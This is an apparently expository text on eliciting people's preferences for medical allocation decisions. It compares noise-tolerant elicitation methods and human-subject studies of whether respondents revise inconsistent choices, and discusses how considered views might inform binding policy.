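The contrast between the two kinds of noise is harder to interpret. Each feature ranged from 1 to 10, so if the values were evenly spread, two patients would typically differ by about 4 on each feature. The same σ would then add about four times as much noise to a comparison under preference noise as under response noise. Active learning may have done worse with preference noise partly because the noise was larger.

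The simulations can't show how often, or by how much, real people break these assumptions. Each simulated respondent changed preferences at most once and usually broke only one assumption, whereas a real person may have shifting weights, use thresholds and make careless mistakes in the same survey. The simulated respondents also never got tired, and difficult questions never made them reconsider what they valued, but a real person might do both after a series of close choices.

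Keswani and colleagues recommend testing both actively chosen and randomly chosen questions on people. They also suggest comparing active learning with a fixed list of questions that were informative about earlier respondents. Such a list could reduce the number of questions needed without depending on the new respondent's first few answers.

### Keeping unlikely hypotheses

A program can allow for mistakes by giving each hypothesis a probability instead of keeping or discarding it. With an error rate of 14 per cent, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis that predicted the respondent's answer by 0.86, and the probability of every other hypothesis by 0.14. The program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A wrong answer lowers the probability of the true hypothesis but never to zero.

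In the example, each of the 16 hypotheses starts at 6.25 per cent. The table shows what happens if the respondent answers all four questions correctly, and then answers the first question correctly again.

| Value of a year of waiting | Elimination | Bayesian, after four answers | Bayesian, after repeating question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 100% | 39% | 69% |
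| 2.25 or more | 0% | 51% | 15% |

After four correct answers, the Bayesian program still gives the higher values a combined 51 per cent chance, because only the first question separated them from 2. That question now divides the probability most evenly, so a program that chooses the most even split would repeat it.

If the respondent gets only the second question wrong, elimination leaves only 1. The Bayesian program assigns a probability of 48 per cent to 1 and 8 per cent to the true value, so later answers can still correct the mistake.

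This protection depends on the assumed error rate. If the program assumed that only 1 per cent of answers were wrong, it would give 2 a probability of 92 per cent after the first four correct answers and might stop there. Repeating a question also helps less if the respondent remembers her earlier answer, because the program would count the repetition as new evidence. Bayes' rule can't assign probability to a hypothesis that isn't on the list, so it doesn't protect against a wrong formula.

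### A budget for inconsistency

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, limit the total size of a respondent's mistakes instead of assigning probabilities to hypotheses. They assume that her utility is a weighted sum of features, with a list of weights w. If she chooses alternative aₖ over bₖ in question k, the method keeps every w for which

w·aₖ − w·bₖ ≥ −εₖ, with every εₖ ≥ 0 and ε₁ + … + ε_K ≤ Γ

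Here εₖ is the amount by which the method allows answer k to contradict the weights, and Γ (gamma) is the maximum total of these amounts over K questions. If Γ is zero, the method reduces to elimination.

In the waiting-time example, we can measure utility in years of life and set Γ to 2. If the respondent wrongly picks B in the first question, her answer contradicts her true weights by 17 − 16 = 1, so the method keeps those weights. If she wrongly picks A in the second question, the contradiction is 16 − 9 = 7, so the method discards them. The method therefore tolerates mistakes on close calls but not on easy questions. Vayanos and colleagues see this as more realistic than an earlier method that limits the number of wrong answers regardless of their size, but that is true only if respondents rarely misread a question.

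The researcher can set Γ from an assumed noise level σ:

Γ = 2σ√K erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

Here p is the intended probability that the mistakes stay within the budget, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian error function. Since Γ grows with the square root of the number of questions, the average budget per question shrinks as the survey gets longer.

The method recommends the alternative with the best worst case:

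max over x of min over w of w·x

Here x ranges over the alternatives and w over the weights that remain. Suppose a hospital scores two policies from 0 to 100 on years of life saved and on fairness to patients who have waited longest. Policy P scores 80 and 30, and policy Q scores 55 and 50. The respondent's two weights add up to 1, and her answers show only that her weight on fairness is between 0.3 and 0.7.

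| Policy | Utility if waiting has weight 0.3 | Utility if waiting has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 65 | 45 |
| Q | 53.5 | 51.5 |

The method recommends Q because its worst case is 51.5, compared with 45 for P, even though P is better over nearly two-thirds of the range. Vayanos and colleagues also offer a version that minimises *regret*, the amount the respondent loses compared with the policy that is best for her. This version recommends P, because she would lose at most 6.5 points with P but could lose 11.5 with Q. The researcher's choice of criterion can therefore change the recommendation even when the answers stay the same.

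The program uses the same worst-case reasoning to choose questions. For each candidate question, it finds the least helpful answer and calculates how good a recommendation it could still guarantee after that answer. It then asks the question with the best guarantee. This guarantee can miss the value of a question. Vayanos and colleagues prove that if a hospital could also choose any blend of its policies, no set of questions would raise the guaranteed utility, although a real person's answers could still help the hospital choose.

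In simulations, the method did best on the measure it was designed to maximise. After ten questions, it guaranteed an average of 0.91 in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for random questions and 0.50 or less for four earlier methods. The results were closer for the recommended item's place in the simulated respondents' true rankings. Its average rank was 4.3, compared with 7.1 for random questions and 4.0 for the best of the earlier methods.

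### A test with real respondents

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* compared this method with choosing questions at random, using human participants. The study used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate 25 policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each policy ranked patients by age and days waited. Participants saw how many years of life a policy would save, the overall survival rate, and, for each of six age groups, the chances of surviving and of getting a bed.

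The researchers recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing careless and repeat participants. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones. About half started with the random questions, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the two sets to make the first set harder to remember. The researchers then used each set of answers to recommend a policy and asked participants which of the two they preferred.

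| Preferred recommendation | Participants |
|---|---|
| From the robust method's questions | 94 |
| From random questions | 61 |
| Indifferent, or both recommendations were the same | 38 |

The reported advantage of 21 per cent means that, among the 155 people who had a preference, 33 more preferred the winning method than preferred the other. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 1 per cent of the time. Random mistakes in the final answer would pull the result towards an even split, so the real advantage may be somewhat larger.

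This is good evidence that a program can choose better questions than random selection does, even when real people give the answers. It doesn't show that Γ helped, because the researchers used the same Γ, about 0.57, for both recommendations and didn't test a version without it. They compared the method only with random questions, which they describe as the next best in the earlier simulations. That is roughly true when measured by guaranteed utility, but one of the earlier methods did better than random questions on true rank.

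The test also can't show whether participants would have preferred the same policy a week later. Each policy was described by 14 numbers, and participants spent an average of 6.5 minutes on the questionnaire, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each of the 21 comparisons. None of them had to live with the policy they picked, though about half said they worked in healthcare.

### Counting mistakes

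*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs neither probabilities for the hypotheses nor an assumed noise level. The program draws several thousand possible lists of weights at random and counts how many of the respondent's answers each one contradicts. It keeps the list that contradicts the fewest answers, along with any that contradict at most two more. The respondent then compares alternatives that different lists rank first. When all the remaining lists rank the same alternative first, the program recommends it.

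In the example with 16 hypotheses, after four correct answers the true value has no mistakes. Nine other values have one mistake, two have two, and four have three. The program would discard only the four values with three mistakes and continue asking.

The researchers tested how well the method found each simulated respondent's favourite among 1,000 alternatives when respondents answered 10 per cent of questions wrongly. They compared it with a Bayesian method and with one that minimises regret but discards any hypothesis that a single answer contradicts. The table shows the average number of questions each method asked and how often it found the favourite.

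| Features | Counting mistakes | Bayesian | Regret with elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 questions, 100% | 12 questions, 97% | 5 questions, 60% |
| 4 | 22 questions, 100% | 18 questions, 99% | 8 questions, 34% |
| 5 | 30 questions, 97% | 26 questions, 97% | 12 questions, 34% |
| 6 | 36 questions, 100% | 36 questions, 100% | 17 questions, 28% |

Elimination asked fewer questions because it stopped too soon. Counting mistakes was about as accurate as the Bayesian method and much faster, which matters when a respondent is waiting. It took about 0.04 seconds per question instead of 2.6 to 5.5. Accuracy fell to 88 per cent in a test where a quarter of the answers were wrong, and Escamocher and colleagues advise allowing more than two extra mistakes in such cases. The researcher therefore still needs some idea of how often people answer wrongly.

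These simulated respondents were as likely to make a mistake on an easy question as on a close call, whereas Γ assumes mistakes are more likely on close calls. The kidney data fit that assumption better, since participants almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. But those participants had volunteered for repeated sessions. In a one-off online survey, more people misread questions or click at random, and one careless answer to an easy question can use up all of Γ, so counting mistakes is probably safer.

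## Finding a considered view among inconsistent answers

An elicitation program that tolerates wrong answers can continue after a respondent contradicts herself, but it resolves the contradiction by taking her most frequent answer. If she picks patient A twice and patient B once, the program treats B as the mistake, even if that was the only time she thought hard about the question. A hospital would do better to follow her *considered view*, the answer she would stand by after seeing the conflict and thinking about it. To find it, researchers can ask her to resolve the conflict, keep only the preferences on which her answers agree, or ask for her reasons and show her what they imply.

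### Asking respondents to resolve the conflict

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. The table shows each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
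| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage initially preferred gambles 1 and 4, which violated his own theory. According to his *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they pick. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble, so they should be ignored. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so anyone who picks gamble 1 should also pick gamble 3. When Savage noticed this, he switched to gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable because gamble 1 offers a certainty worth keeping, while gambles 3 and 4 are both uncertain.

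Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of these choices, showed each of them an argument for the position they had rejected, and asked them to choose again. Few people changed their answers, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money hypothetical, but a later repeat with 147 people and real payments also found no overall movement towards the principle. In that study, 32 of the 60 people who first violated the principle switched after reading Savage's argument, and 33 of the 87 who first respected it switched after reading Allais's. Nobody repeated the choices without reading an argument, so some of these switches may have been ordinary inconsistency.

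Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, worried that people might defer to a researcher who explains a principle to them, so they asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, to adopt rules before seeing the gambles. A participant who adopted transitivity, for example, agreed that if she chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her. Otherwise, she would choose between A and C herself. Any of these decisions could determine her payment, so she had a reason to adopt only rules she wanted to follow.

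Between 82 and 90 per cent of participants adopted each of six standard rules. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", and only 5 to 15 per cent adopted each of these. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles selected to provoke violations. Those who had adopted a rule were no more likely to follow it. They violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

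Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave the conflict as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
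| Same answer to a repeated question | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

For transitivity and repeated questions, most revisions favoured the rule. People who had given cyclic or changed answers usually agreed that these were mistakes, which supports researchers who treat them that way, at least for gambles.

A researcher can't tell from a cycle alone which answer was wrong. A respondent who prefers patient a to b, b to c and c to a can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing the first gives the order b, c, a, reversing the second gives c, a, b, and reversing the third gives a, b, c. Each patient comes first in one of these orders, so a hospital would need to know which preference she reversed and whether she would reverse the same one again.

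### Whether people revise to please the researcher

Participants may have revised their choices because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral language, letting participants leave conflicts unresolved and showing them only rules they had chosen. They also argue that participants who wanted to please would have adopted the opposite rules too. That shows participants weren't accepting every rule, but someone who wanted to look sensible would also have adopted the standard rules and rejected their opposites.

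When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79 per cent of the time for standard rules and 36 per cent for opposite rules. The difference suggests that the content of the rule mattered. But 36 per cent is high for rules designed to be unappealing, so some people probably change their choices to fit whatever rule is on the screen.

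An online follow-up with 500 people gives more reason for doubt. It tested only the *independence* rule, which is closely related to Savage's principle. Under this rule, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't reverse someone's preference between them. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent. Online participants may have paid less attention, and independence is harder to understand than transitivity, but these revisions provide no evidence that people found the standard rule more convincing than its opposite.

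People can also leave a conflict unrevised without having considered and rejected consistency. In a version of the laboratory experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose without a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last. Many had probably grown tired of revising.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tested whether such violations are mistakes. It distinguishes experiments that present a rule in abstract terms from those that give people arguments about their own choices. This difference may help explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants moved towards the rules when Slovic and Tversky's did not, since people may find a rule harmless until they see what they would have to give up to follow it.

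A kidney survey could check for this kind of pressure by also asking respondents to reconsider answers that were already consistent. If respondents changed them almost as often as inconsistent answers, the researcher would have little reason to trust the revisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out this comparison to avoid tiring people.

### Keeping only what the answers agree on

A researcher can also leave the conflict unresolved and use only the rankings it doesn't affect. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose roughly this rule: x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a respondent makes the following choices.

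| Patients she can choose from | Her choice |
|---|---|
| a and b | a |
| b and c | b |
| a and c | c |
| a, b and c | a |

Her choices between pairs form a cycle. But she never chooses b when a is available, so a ranks above b. She also never chooses c when b is available, so b ranks above c. The rule doesn't rank a against c, because she chooses each of them once when the other is available. The hospital's recommendation is therefore patient a, the only one with nobody ranked above him.

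The ranking can't contain a cycle, although it isn't transitive. Suppose the rule ranked a above b, b above c and c above a, and the respondent had to choose from all three. The presence of a would rule out b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a, leaving her nothing to choose. This contradicts the assumption that she chooses something. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

The argument works only if the respondent chooses from all the alternatives in the supposed cycle at once. If we remove the last row of the table, the rule reproduces her cycle. A survey that shows only two patients at a time, like Freedman and colleagues' study, therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

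The rule is also very sensitive to noise. If a respondent departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time and sees the same pair 20 times, the chance that she never departs from it is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the rule would leave about 95 per cent of such pairs unranked. For an easy pair with a departure rate of 1 per cent, it would leave only about 18 per cent unranked. Once she has compared every pair, more questions can only remove rankings.

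A researcher could relax "never" to "at most 20 per cent of the time, whatever else is on offer". Any cycle would then need at least five patients. If the patients in a cycle were the only ones on offer, each could receive at most 20 per cent of the respondent's choices, and those shares have to add up to 100 per cent. But the researcher would now be dismissing the respondent's less frequent answers as errors, which the original rule never requires.

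Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule can't always rank the alternatives, and they allow for refinements. A researcher might exclude choices made under conditions known to cause mistakes, such as answers from a respondent who misread the survival figures. The rule can't detect such mistakes by itself, because a respondent who makes the same mistake every time gives answers that don't conflict.

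### Asking for reasons and showing people the result

A respondent's reasons can reveal errors that her choices don't. Mongin (2019) argues that experiments should record people's reflective judgments as well as their choices, and give special attention to participants whose judgments show them to be rational. But deciding who qualifies is difficult. If a researcher counts people as rational because they accept transitivity, she can't then use their acceptance as evidence for transitivity.

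Reasons can also make each choice more informative. Andi Peng and colleagues (2024) asked people which option they preferred and which features made it preferable. In their tests, learning accurate preferences this way took fewer comparisons than using choices alone. Suppose a respondent chooses a patient who has waited longer, has more dependents and would gain more years of life. Any or several of these advantages could explain her choice. If she says that only waiting time mattered, the researcher can set the other two aside for now.

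But the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made. The researcher would therefore be safer treating her explanation as a prediction and testing it. He could show her a patient who has waited longer and another who is better in both other respects. If she picks the second patient, her explanation was incomplete, and he can ask her about that.

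WeBuildAI, in which models vote on people's behalf, lets participants check their models before the models vote. Lee and colleagues developed it with a food rescue organisation in Pittsburgh that had to decide which local charities should receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built two models of their own views:

- Participants chose between pairs of charities described by features such as distance, poverty and the date of the last donation, and a program learned a model from their choices.
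- They also wrote an explicit rule by giving points to the features.

Participants whose views had changed while they worked on the rules could answer a new set of comparisons. The researchers then showed participants how the two models weighed the features and where their recommendations differed. Participants chose the model that represented them better, and most chose the one learned from their comparisons. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident in their models and that the process revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff made decisions.

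This procedure gives a respondent something specific to disagree with. If her model gives a kidney to someone she would have turned down, she can change the model or reconsider her view. Her approval is weaker evidence about the model than her disagreement, because people may approve of any plausible model presented as their own, much as they accepted altered answers in the choice-blindness experiments. A stricter test would show each respondent her own model and one fitted to someone else's answers, without saying which was which, and check whether she preferred her own.

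Discussion can bring up reasons a respondent wouldn't have thought of alone. Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues (2013) examined deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public reads briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Afterwards, more participants ranked the options as if they lay along a shared line, such as from least to most public spending, and liked options less the further they were from their favourite in either direction. If everyone's rankings fit the same line in this way, majority votes can't form a cycle. The change was largest on issues that had received little public attention, and the details of kidney allocation are probably such an issue.

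This shows that deliberation can help people agree on what a question is about, but not that their new views are more accurate or that a different group would have reached the same ones.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the mediator. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. Participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But people can support a statement because it avoids what they disagree about. Everyone in a group might endorse "waiting time should count" and still disagree about every close pair of patients.

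### Whether there is a considered view to find

Economists who want to correct people's choices often try to work out what a person would choose if she had full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this *preference purification*. They object that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would emerge if the shell stopped distorting them. They see no reason in psychology to believe that such an agent exists.

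In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is displayed prominently and fruit when the fruit is. He may know everything relevant about both foods and make no error of reasoning. How much he wants the cake may simply depend on how the cafeteria displays it, and perfect logic wouldn't change that. So he may not have a real preference for fruit that the display of cake led him to ignore.

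The same could be true of a respondent who favours patient A when years of life are at the top of the screen and patient B when waiting time is. Even if she reads every number carefully and reasons without mistakes, she can deduce from logic alone that her two answers conflict, but not how many years of life a year of waiting is worth. Savage was in a similar position, because his principle didn't determine which answer to change. He could have satisfied it by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 instead of from gamble 4 to gamble 3.

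The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This is convincing when the mistake is about a fact. If a respondent chose patient A because she thought he would gain 25 years, when he would gain 5, we can ask her again without a theory of her hidden preferences. Hausman's argument helps less when her answers conflict even though she has all the facts right.

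Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids much of the objection because it doesn't look for hidden preferences. Bernheim explains that they define welfare directly by choice, not by well-being or underlying objectives. If the respondent's answer depends on which row comes first, the rule leaves the two patients unranked. The objection applies again when a researcher refines the rule by discarding some of the respondent's choices. He then needs evidence that she made a mistake, and inconsistency alone isn't enough.

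A defender of revision and deliberation can accept that the respondent had no settled view beforehand. On this account, she forms one by comparing her answers and considering reasons, and it has authority because she accepts it fully aware of the alternatives. This seems the best reply, but it makes the result depend on the procedure. Respondents who hear the case for waiting time first may form a different view from those who hear the case for years of life first, and both groups may sincerely endorse their views. A researcher can check for this by randomising the order of the arguments. If the final views still differ by order, the researcher has found two considered views, and neither group has made a mistake that more reflection would obviously correct.

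### From a considered view to a binding decision

Researchers disagree about how much power such results should have. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper by researchers in several disciplines, argues that people lose trust when they take part in a consultation that has no visible effect on policy. It describes a 2018 consultation in Taiwan in which more than 4,000 people spent four weeks deliberating online about how to regulate Uber, and legislators turned the results into law.

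Revel and Pénigaud (2025) are more cautious about using AI for this purpose. They stress that the setting in which people make a decision shapes their preferences, so researchers can seldom capture those preferences objectively. They support using AI-assisted elicitation to explore what a group thinks and where it might agree, but warn against using it to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact. They also worry that people could gradually lose power to such systems.

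Both positions allow elicited views to influence a decision, as they did in Taiwan, where legislators still had to adopt the results. A hospital could do the same by giving its allocation committee the respondents' revised answers, their reasons and the pairs they couldn't settle. The committee could then reject a recommendation that depended on the order of the questions, and would have to explain its decision to the patients. If the hospital applied the fitted model directly, nobody would be responsible for noticing that the order of the questions had changed the recommendation.
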